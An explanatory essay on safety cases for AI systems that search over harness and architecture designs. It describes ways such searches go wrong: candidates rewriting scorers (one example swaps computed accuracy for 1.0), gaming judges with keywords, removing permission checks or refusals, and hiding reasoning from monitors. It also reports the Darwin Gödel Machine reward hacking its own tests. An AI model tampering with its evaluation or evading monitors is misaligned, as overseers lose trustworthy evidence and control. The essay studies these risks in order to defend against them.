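# Minimum safety cases for AI systems that search over AI designs

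## How AI systems search over AI designs

In automated design search, an AI system searches for improvements to another AI system's design or to its own. A language model proposes a change to the design, usually by writing code. A scoring program tests the changed system on a set of tasks, and the changes that score well become starting points for further proposals. People choose the goal and the tests, but may not read any of the individual changes.

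*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI systems searching over AI designs to I. J. Good's 1966 speculation about machines that design more capable successors. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones. The Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, was to rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help, a requirement that has kept it impractical. Today's searches accept a change because it scored better on a test, without a human judge or a proof, so most questions about trusting them are about the test.

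### What the search can change

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The model architecture is the structure those numbers fill, including the layers, the memory and the attention mechanism that relates one part of a text to another. The harness, sometimes called the scaffold, is the code around the model. In a coding assistant, the harness picks the files that go into the prompt, runs the commands the model outputs, trims long conversations, pauses for approval before risky steps and determines when the job is finished. Ordinary training changes only the weights, while the searches described here change the architecture or the harness.

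A system that searches over harness designs has a lot of code to change. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) cites an audit of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code that classed about 98.4% of the code base as harness, including permission checks. Lines of code are a poor guide to where ability comes from, but *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where changing only the harness around a fixed model produced a sixfold difference on the same benchmark.

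Tuning a coding harness by hand can make it worse. Sengupta and Wang spent four rounds adding published techniques to a harness and running it on 89 tasks. It solved 15 with every addition switched off and 17 in the best round. Adding a self-evaluation step then reduced the count to 13, and a further bundle of features reduced it to 12. One cause was that one feature compressed tool outputs and another cached the summaries, so later steps worked from truncated information. Interactions like this make people want to automate the search, but they still occur when it is automated.

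### The search loop

The proposer is the AI system that writes new designs. Each design is a candidate until the search accepts it. The evaluator (tasks, data and scoring code) scores the candidate, and a selection rule determines which designs to keep and which to edit next. The incumbent is the best design accepted so far. An archive stores earlier candidates, including failures, with their scores and often their logs. A design's lineage is the chain of accepted designs it descends from.

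*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lineage of harnesses from a search on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The lineage runs from candidate 0 through candidates 2, 4, 8 and 10, each an edit of the one before. The edits added, in turn, retrieval from the repository's history, a fix for interpreter compatibility, a way to look up code by symbol, and compression of large patches. Between the first and last harness, the score on the tasks used for the search rose from 67.60% to 79.20%. On 200 tasks not used in the search, it rose from 67.10% to 75.40%, a gain of 8.3 points compared with 11.6 on the search tasks.

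The rule for selecting which design to edit next affects how well the search performs. HarnessFlow chooses from the five best candidates, favoring those with higher scores and those it has edited fewer times. On three benchmarks, this rule averaged 79.33%, compared with 73.93% when Hong and colleagues selected by score alone. The next good design often descends from a candidate other than the current best, so a reviewer who tracks only the current best will not anticipate it.

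### A harness search: Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues' system, Meta-Harness, uses Claude Code running Opus 4.6 as its proposer. The model inside the harness under test stays frozen. Each harness tried so far has a directory containing its source code, scores and execution traces, which record the prompts, tool calls and outputs from each test run.

At each iteration the proposer searches these directories with terminal commands, because the whole archive would not fit into its context. In the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per iteration, about 41% of them source code and 40% traces. It then writes new candidate harnesses, each a single Python file, following a short document that specifies where to write and which files it may not modify. A quick check confirms that each new file loads and runs, and a separate program scores it on the search set, the tasks whose results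 the proposer can see. The scores and traces go into a new directory, and the loop repeats. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. The best harnesses are then evaluated on a final test.

One run used TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks. The starting harness, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4% on the run's own scoring. The first two candidates scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. The proposer concluded from the logs that the cleanup instruction was making the agent delete things it still needed. It dropped the instruction, and the next candidate scored 63.3%. The three after that did worse. The seventh candidate left the rest of the harness unchanged and added one step before the first model call, in which a shell command lists the installed languages,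 package managers and files, and the harness puts that list in the prompt. This candidate had the best score up to that point, and the change took about 80 lines of code.

The final harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6 on the public leaderboard, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next best. Each margin amounts to between one and two of the 89 tasks, which the search also used for feedback. Lee and colleagues call this reuse of tasks standard practice for the benchmark, and checked the evolved code for task-specific strings.

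Their other experiments are better evidence, because they kept the test tasks out of the search. In text classification, the discovered harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. In mathematics, a discovered harness raised accuracy on 200 unseen olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search, but it beat plain keyword retrieval by only 1.3 points. Hong and colleagues later ran Meta-Harness on six benchmarks with held-out tests. It raised the average score from 58.59% to 65.53%, while their own method reached 69.48%. Because they were presenting a competing method, their result is stronger evidence that Meta-Harness works than that their own method is better.

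Lee and colleagues also varied what the proposer could see. In text classification, the median candidate reached 34.6% when the proposer saw only scores and code, 34.9% when written summaries were added, and 50.0% with full traces. The search is therefore effective because the proposer sees a detailed record of how candidates behave under evaluation, and a proposer would need that same record to exploit the evaluator.

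### An architecture search: ASI-Arch

A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to length. A designer must decide what to write into that memory, what to erase and how to read it back. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave these decisions to an AI system, ASI-Arch, using DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers, as the baseline.

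The proposer in ASI-Arch draws on past experiments and on notes from about 100 papers, and writes a new architecture as code. Automated checks reject proposals that are near-copies or contain obvious faults, such as letting the model see later words while it predicts earlier ones. The system then trains the candidate from scratch and scores it:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ loss) + σ(Δ benchmark) + judge]

The two Δ terms measure improvement over the baseline in prediction error and in benchmark accuracy. The function σ flattens large values so that neither term can dominate. The judge, another language model, rates novelty, efficiency and elegance between 0 and 1. As the measured gains level off later in the search, the judge's ratings account for more of the difference between candidates. Xu and colleagues intended this effect.

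The search trained 1,773 candidates at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The team then trained about 150 candidates at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art in that comparison. It trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average accuracy, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34 points.

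The paper first appeared under a title that likened the result to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and its tone annoyed many readers. Some asked, more usefully, whether thousands of trials against the same benchmarks had simply fitted the designs to those benchmarks, and whether designs that win at small scale also win at large scale. The current version of the paper bears on both questions. Across the five finalists, the average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on six new ones. Some of the gain seems to be real, but less than half of it carried over to the new benchmarks, and even that is hard to separate from noise. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of one reading benchmark. This makes the comparison unreliable for ranking designs that differ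 by a few tenths of a point.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, runs a similar loop over algorithms. Lee and colleagues describe a language model that mutates programs drawn from a scored database, with targets such as mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and low-level code for chips. Most of these targets have a clear numerical score, but an architecture's quality can be estimated only after training, through a chain of proxies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these proxies are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

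### When a search is recursive

A search is recursive if the accepted design helps produce the next one, either as the proposer or as a component of it. Being the text that the proposer edits is not enough, since every search with an incumbent would then be recursive.

Ordinary neural architecture search fails this test. An algorithm picks from layers and connections that people specified in advance, and finding a better network does not change the algorithm. ASI-Arch can invent far more freely, but it also fails because the language model that writes its proposals does not run on the architectures the system discovers. Meta-Harness fails because it keeps Claude Code as its proposer throughout. It is close to being recursive, though, because it produces better harnesses for coding agents and its proposer is a coding agent.

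The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, qualifies as a system that searches over AI designs. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. It starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code. The search scores the edited copy on programming tasks and stores it in an archive, then picks an agent from the archive to edit itself in turn. If solving the benchmark and rewriting an agent require the same skill, an agent that has become better at programming should also make better edits. The score on the full Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent cannot change one component, a hand-written mechanism that uses past results to produce the instruction about what to improve.

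Hyperagents opens that component to editing as well. A single program contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. During runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the meta agents built a tracker for past scores and a written memory of what had worked. Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved programs to a new job, grading olympiad mathematics, to find out which part had improved. They allowed 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero. An evolved meta agent, starting from the original task agent, gained 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evolved task agent paired with the original meta agent gained 0.10. So the improvement procedure had itself improved. However, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of any gain from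 there comes from learning the correct format.

The recursion in Hyperagents is still limited. The weights stay frozen, and people set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. They credit the fixed parts with making the experiments safer and more stable, but they have already tried letting the system edit the parent-selection rule, and they name the evaluation process as a promising next part to let it modify. That change would matter most to anyone who has to vouch for such a system, because the evaluator is the main source of evidence that a modification helped.

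### Cost, speed and reversal

Testing a harness means running a finished model on some tasks. In the HarnessFlow experiments, each candidate ran five times over roughly 100 tasks. The final harnesses cost around ten cents a task, so evaluating a candidate cost about $50, excluding the cost of the agent that wrote it. Testing an architecture means training a model from scratch. ASI-Arch's first stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six per candidate, on models too small to be useful for much besides comparison. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) trained its candidates at 150 million parameters with a budget based on 15 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times ASI-Arch's computation per candidate.

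Architecture search relies on testing small models in place of the large one that would be deployed, so its safety case needs an extra step arguing that results from the small models apply to the large one. Harness search can directly test the system being improved, but it can also produce dozens of changes in an afternoon, more than most teams could review carefully.

Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. An operator can restore the old harness file, though the effects of what the new harness did while running may remain. Weights trained for one architecture generally do not fit another, so undoing an architecture change requires having kept the old model or training it again. Because large training runs are expensive, somebody has to approve one before a new architecture can matter, which gives people a chance to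 review the design. Harness search has no such review point unless someone adds one.

### How far such searches had got by late 2026

Harnesses found by automated search have outscored good hand-built ones on average. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, HarnessFlow's harnesses averaged 69.48% over six benchmarks, against 64.82% for OpenAI's Codex, the best hand-built harness in the comparison. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the best hand-built harness was Claude Code, and HarnessFlow's lead shrank to 2.73 points over three benchmarks. On one of those, an online shopping task, several hand-built harnesses scored higher than HarnessFlow's. The method also needs tasks that a program can grade, which rules out much of what people want from an assistant.

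Architecture search has become more elaborate. Liu and colleagues ran 16 agents, each with a background in a different discipline, for 80 rounds of proposal, review, coding and training. Their best design, scaled to 1.3 billion parameters, beat a strong recent baseline in every category they tested. When the search optimized only prediction error, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests. The agents that proposed and coded designs and the two reviewers that vetted each proposal all ran on GPT-6 Astra, so a blind spot in that model could pass through every stage. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the same kind of loop to training data and training algorithms. None of the architecture results described here goes beyond 1.3 billion parameters, which is almost certainly far below the size of the models proposing the designs. Any recursive improvement in these systems happens through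 the harness.

### What can go wrong

- A candidate raises its score by exploiting or altering the evaluator.
- The gain is luck, or holds only for the tasks the search used.
- An edit that helps the score removes a permission check or weakens a refusal, and no test in the loop measures either.
- A new architecture or harness moves the system's reasoning to where monitors cannot follow it.
- Candidate code does damage during its first test, before anyone has judged it.
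- A bad edit enters the lineage early, and by the time somebody notices, later designs depend on it or its effects have spread outside the system.
- Changes arrive faster than people can review them, and nobody has clear authority to halt the search.

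## What the safety case has to claim

A team that wants to run a design search has to persuade someone, such as a manager, a customer or a regulator, that these failures are unlikely or limited enough to accept. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

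Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces took them up later, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in one standard notation, a tree of goals with evidence at the tips. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

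One small claim about a coding harness is that no accepted edit lets the agent run a destructive command without approval. The evidence might be a log of 500 test runs in which the agent tried to delete files and the harness paused every time. The log does not establish the claim without an argument that the approval check sits in a file the proposer cannot write to, that every command passes through that file, and that the 500 runs included the kinds of command the agent uses in practice. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would break one of those steps, for example that an edit could open a route for commands that bypasses the file. The team then has to close the route, show that it does not exist, or settle for a weaker claim.

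The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template for frontier AI that attaches test results directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why those results are enough.

### Benchmarks, risk assessments and checklists

A benchmark result is only one piece of evidence, because a benchmark can miss changes that its tasks don't exercise. HarnessFlow's final harness would have scored the same on its held-out software repairs if an edit had removed a permission check that those repairs never triggered. Safety benchmarks can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose limited internal use exposed failures that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures,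 and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who points to faults that are rare enough for evaluations to miss but common enough to occur in deployment. If a fault appears once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has a 95% chance of missing it, but a million runs in deployment would produce it about a hundred times.

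A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and it may show that the risk is too high. A safety case is an argument, based on that assessment, that the risk left after precautions is acceptable. A checklist records that people took certain steps. The gate in a design search is such a checklist, and the safety case has to show why passing it is enough.

Having a safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms what its writers already believed. A gain of eight points on a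 benchmark can encourage the same kind of confidence in an AI design search.

### Each design, or the search that produces them

A team could write a safety case for every design the search accepts. That is reasonable for new architectures headed for large training runs, since there are few of them and each takes months. But nobody will write a safety case for each of the 60 or so harnesses in a Meta-Harness run. The alternative is to write a single case for the search process, arguing that with this proposer, gate and set of limits, any design that comes out will be acceptable.

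A case for the process has to cover designs that nobody has seen yet, and the errors add up. Suppose a share *h* of candidates is unsafe, and the gate lets an unsafe candidate through with probability *m*. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe design gets through in *N* candidates is

1 − (1 − *hm*)^*N*

If *h* is 5% and *m* is 10%, figures chosen only for illustration, one run of 60 candidates has a 26% chance of accepting at least one unsafe design, and ten such runs have a 95% chance. A gate that catches nine in ten unsafe designs is therefore a poor filter for a search, even if it sounds respectable as a test of a single design. These figures also assume that candidates are independent, which is generous. If removing a check raises the agent's score, the search will tend to return to that edit, and each return is another chance to find a version that the gate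 misses.

The team should probably certify both the search process and the design it wants to deploy, at different rates. The safety case for the process covers what happens during the search. It expires after a set number of accepted changes, or as soon as someone replaces the model that proposes changes with a stronger one. A shorter case covers the design, and a person reads that case before the team deploys the design.

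### A precedent from medical devices

US regulators can already approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

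Under the guidance, a plan includes a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including their effects on one another. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner. In its plan, the company would name that change, specify which scans it will hold back for testing, set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-alarm rate for the new version, and explain how it will tell hospitals about the update. It would not release a version that failed to meet those thresholds. Teaching the software to find tumors as well would generally fall outside the plan, because that is a new intended use.

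Much of this carries over to a harness search. The description of modifications becomes a list of files the proposer may edit, perhaps including the prompts, retrieval and memory but not the permission checks. The protocol becomes the gate. The assessment of combined effects also matters, because Sengupta and Wang found that features that looked sensible individually made their harness worse when combined.

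But the stroke company knows what it will change. A search is valuable mostly because it finds changes nobody had listed, like the Meta-Harness edit that put an inventory of installed software into the prompt. A plan for a search can limit where the changes fall and what the results must satisfy, but it cannot name the changes, and the FDA would be unlikely to authorize a plan that open-ended. The stroke software also does not choose its own modifications to satisfy the protocol, whereas a proposer writes each candidate to do better on the tests. In a recursive search, an accepted change can alter the proposer itself, so the process that reviewers approved may no longer be the one running. The FDA is also an outside body with legal power to refuse, and that check is missing when a developer approves the plan for its own search.

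### The claim and its seven premises

No standard for this kind of search appears to exist yet. The version below is an assembly. It takes the fixed evaluation from the Hyperagents experiments, the concern about reward hacking from ASI-Arch, and the rules on containment, monitoring, rollback and stopping from guidelines that OpenAI published in 2026. The top claim is:

> Running this search within its stated limits does not pose an unacceptable risk, and neither does using any design it accepts for the stated purpose.

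The limits specify which parts may change, which models and tasks are involved, how much computation the search may use, and how many changes it may accept before the team must renew the case. Seven premises support the claim.

1. Separation: the search cannot write to the tests, scorers and records that determine what it keeps, and cannot see the hidden test data.
2. Real gain: an accepted design is better at the intended job, beyond luck and beyond the tasks used in the search.
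3. Preserved safety: an accepted design keeps the safety properties of the design it replaces, such as refusals, permission checks and limits on access.
4. Monitorability: a monitor can detect misbehavior from the system's reasoning and actions at least as reliably as before.
5. Confinement: candidate code, including code that the gate later rejects, cannot affect anything outside its test environment.
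6. Reversibility: the team can return to an earlier accepted design, and can trace and as far as possible undo what later designs changed.
7. Authority to stop: named people and automatic triggers can halt the search, and the team has settled in advance when they must.

Keeping the search separate from the tests is more important than its place in a list suggests. The evidence that gains are real and that safety is preserved comes from those tests, so a search that can write to them can produce false evidence of both.

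The claim leaves out some dangers, including theft. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could misuse an AI company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company never built or deployed a dangerous model. An architecture search produces such discoveries, and all seven premises could hold while somebody copies them. A developer working near the frontier would need a separate argument about security.

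### What fails when a premise is missing

The safety case is "minimum" if each of its seven premises is necessary. A premise is necessary if there is a possible failure that the evidence for the other six would not reveal.

Without separation, a candidate could alter the scorer to report a better result and a clean safety test, and every number in the case would look right. Without real gain, the search could accept a design that was only lucky or overfitted to the test, as ASI-Arch's finalists partly seem to have been. This affects safety as well as usefulness, because every change carries some risk. The team would be accepting that risk for no benefit, and later edits would build on the change.

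Suppose an edit removes the pause for approval before risky commands. The agent really does finish more tasks, and the scorer measures the gain correctly, so only a test of whether safety was preserved would catch the problem. The safety case also has to claim monitorability, because such tests can miss some unsafe behavior. A new architecture could store its intermediate reasoning as numbers in memory instead of writing it as text, pass every test, and later misbehave in ways that a monitor reading the text cannot see.

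Confinement is necessary because the gate can evaluate a candidate only after running it, and by then the candidate's code may already have deleted files or reached the internet. Reversibility is necessary because a flaw may be discovered only after, say, twenty more edits have been accepted. The team then needs to know which designs and data descend from the flawed design, and needs a good version to restore. Someone with the authority to halt the search must also be on duty at all hours. Otherwise, the search could continue after a monitor raises an alert, even if every other part of the case works as intended.

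So each premise is doing some work. Whether seven are enough is a different matter, and somebody may well find an eighth.

### From prompt edits to frontier training

The premises are the same for every search, but the evidence needed to support them varies. Each row of the table adds to the evidence required in the rows above it.

| Search | What an accepted change can affect | What the case has to add |
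|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits around a small frozen model with no tools | The text the model produces | Hidden test tasks, a rerun of the refusal tests, a copy of the old prompt |
| Code edits to a harness around a strong model with a terminal | Files, passwords, network access, permission checks | An isolated test environment, protection for the code that enforces permissions, a record of side effects |
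| Recursive harness search | The way the search proposes later changes | Tests of the proposer itself, a limit on generations before renewal |
| Architecture search on small models | The structure and all the weights of a new model | Fresh evidence on safety and monitoring for each architecture |
| Architecture search for a frontier training run | The developer's next main model | Evidence that small-model results hold at scale, checks during training, approval of the run |

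The safety case for the first row might fit on a page, because the prompt is readable, the model is unchanged, and the worst outcome is bad text.

A safety case needs much more evidence when the search changes the model's architecture rather than just its harness. A new harness runs the same model, so the weights still contain whatever the model learned in training about refusing requests, and the team has to check how the harness affects that behavior. A new architecture generally needs new weights, and the old model's test results provide little evidence about them.

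The last row is the hardest. A model as small as ASI-Arch's lacks the ability to show most of the behavior that makes a frontier model dangerous, so the team learns almost nothing about the large version from a clean safety test on the small one. The safety case then has to depend on confining and monitoring the large run while it happens, and on somebody's willingness to stop an expensive run halfway.

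### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

At that end of the range, OpenAI has begun to use the term. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

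The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express reported, OpenAI recommends that developers clean their training data, penalize models that exploit the test environment, and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. It also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and to store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

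The operational guidelines come closer to what a safety engineer would recognize. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes a written dissent in which a colleague looks for holes, or defeaters, in the finished case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case. Another rule, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, concerns reversibility and says that a developer should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as in generating data or grading, so that it can remove the effects.

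OpenAI limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning and excluded internal and external deployment. A harness search around a frozen model involves no training, so the guidelines would not cover it, even at a frontier laboratory. They would cover an architecture search only when a frontier model with the new architecture reached reinforcement learning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the full list a good one to aspire to, but he did not think that doing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also distrusts enumeration as a way to deal with the remaining risk. He has a point, because a list covers only the hazards that somebody thought of.

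By November OpenAI was using safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists among new requirements that slow the company's releases. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It relies on sandboxing and monitoring most heavily during research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. The same approach would suit a design search, whose candidates are by definition untested. OpenAI also says it monitors all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools. That should cover a harness search that uses such a model as its proposer, so it closes part of the gap left by the September guidelines.

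On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough to turn out false, as a premise should be. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi complained that the assessors get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

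### The objection from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases could work well for frontier AI, but argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea without much of the method. Safety engineers work on a system from the start of design until it is retired. They identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Most of the AI work that Feakins and colleagues review focuses on deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing serious. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. If AI developers skip those methods, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs.

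This objection applies especially to design search, where a gate at the end of each iteration repeats the same pattern on a smaller scale. The search generates a candidate by any means, tests it, and keeps it if nothing looks wrong. To answer the objection, a team would need evidence about how the search produces its candidates, including which files the proposer can reach, what its instructions encourage, and which hazards people considered before the first run.

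Practice has moved some way toward the critics' position. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training, well before release. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Another reply is that the established methods may not work on advanced AI, however faithfully developers copy them. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes from inside the safety-assurance community at the University of York, where the three critics also work. Engineers there start by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate, and they usually consider intended use rather than attack. Long argues that these steps raise unsolved scientific problems when the AI is highly capable. In a design search, for example, the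 boundary moves whenever an accepted edit gives the agent a new tool, and a proposer optimizing for a higher score can behave like an attacker on the gate even if nobody intended an attack.

The critics concede part of this, since they expect many quantitative methods, and formal proofs about software in particular, to struggle with systems of this kind. For catastrophic risk, they fall back on a British principle that a developer should reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But they also remark that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. No cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the principle sets no point at which developers can stop reducing the risk from the worst hazards.

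Westover rejects safety cases, at least as a way to decide how fast AI development should go. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects safety cases to rest on loose judgment and to give companies under pressure to continue a stamp of approval for doing so. He would prefer blunter rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research and development, which would directly restrict the proposers in design searches. Clymer defends safety cases on more modest grounds. He expects most of their value to come from helping the researchers who write them think more clearly. But setting out to argue for safety can also encourage motivated reasoning, which a dissent by somebody with no stake in the run can partly remedy.

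Westover's argument is strong for an architecture search that feeds a frontier training run, because there is hardly any evidence on scale and monitoring. It is much weaker for a prompt search on a small model, where a team can test most of the premises directly and survive being wrong about the rest. For searches between these two, a team that cannot support one of the premises has a reason to delay the search, but this only helps if its managers are willing to delay it on those grounds.

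## Keeping the search apart from its evaluation

A design search can corrupt its own evaluation through three channels. It can write to the evaluator, for example by changing the scoring code or the saved results. It can read data that should be hidden from it, such as the expected answers. It can also learn about the evaluator from the scores it receives, because a search that tries enough candidates will find out which features score well. A team can block writing and reading, at least in principle, but it can only limit what the search learns from scores, because the search needs them to improve its designs.

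Blocking writes does not close the other two channels. Suppose a team is improving an assistant that reviews contracts, and puts the scoring program on a machine the search cannot write to. If a file of expected answers is still in the assistant's working folder, the assistant can copy them. If the team deletes the file, the proposer can still detect that explanations containing certain legal terms score higher, and add those terms to every explanation. A check that the scoring program is unchanged would pass in both cases. Wahi (2026) ran searches over several months, mostly on legal documents, and reports both failures in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*.

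### Blocking writes to the evaluator

The usual way to block writes is to divide the system into a part the search may edit and a protected part it can't. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a working example built by one independent researcher. The system uses language-model agents to search for solutions to research problems, and it can also propose changes to its own harness. The editable part contains prompts, tools, stored lessons and the instructions for the agent that proposes the changes. The protected part contains the scorers, hidden data, archive, budget and gate. Ganesan's rule was that the system may edit whatever it has a legitimate reason to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade.

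Protecting the scorer would achieve little if the score depended on the agents' own reports of what they had done. The protected code therefore logs tool calls itself and scores each solution in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment separate from the one the agent worked in. A proposed harness edit then has to pass a gate with four checks:

1. The edit changes only editable files, and no more than 12 of them. Every protected file must match the original byte for byte.
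2. The score does not fall by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either the search tasks or the held-out tasks.
3. The new harness costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
4. The score does not rise by more than 0.3. An edit with a larger gain waits for a person to review it, since a jump that big may well come from a fault in the scorer.

The byte comparison provides the best evidence for a safety case because it has an exact answer and requires no judgment about an edit's purpose. The rest of the gate has had very little testing. Ganesan reports only one self-written change that reached the gate, a set of four lessons drawn from earlier runs. The change raised the score on the search tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run. This result doesn't show how the gate would handle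 an edit that exploited the tests.

### An audit of harness tampering

Other searches leave more of the harness open to editing. According to Ganesan, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine documented it reward hacking its own tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) systematically checks the released runs of five systems for harness tampering, which it defines as an edit that corrupts how results are run, measured, selected, recorded or passed on. Its example is a large, mostly harmless change containing two lines that replace the accuracy just computed with 1.0 before the harness saves it.

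They classify each case along two axes. One is the role of the code where the failure occurs:

- Execution loads and runs a candidate.
- Evaluation turns its outputs into scores.
- Selection determines which candidates to keep.
- Recording saves results and versions.
- Propagation supplies records, memory or code to later rounds.

The other axis is the obligation that the edit violates, of which there are seven:

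- Measurement validity: the measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it.
- Representational fidelity: a record matches what happened.
- Procedural integrity: a calculation or decision follows the procedure set for it.
- Authorization: an action stays within its permitted limits.
- Protected state: protected files and data remain intact.
- Provenance: each result carries the right source, run and version.
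- Completeness: nothing required is missing, such as a test that failed.

The edit that saves 1.0 belongs under recording and representational fidelity. Neither axis depends on intent or on whether the edit helped the candidate, so an ordinary bug that drops failed tests from an average would count as tampering. That is sensible for a safety case, but "tampering" sounds too sinister for some of the findings.

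Nobody had reliable labels for real harness edits, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits whose labels they knew. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches over agent workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. Each pair had a tampering edit and a harmless edit for the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not find the tampering just by recognizing the model's style. People checked a subset of the pairs.

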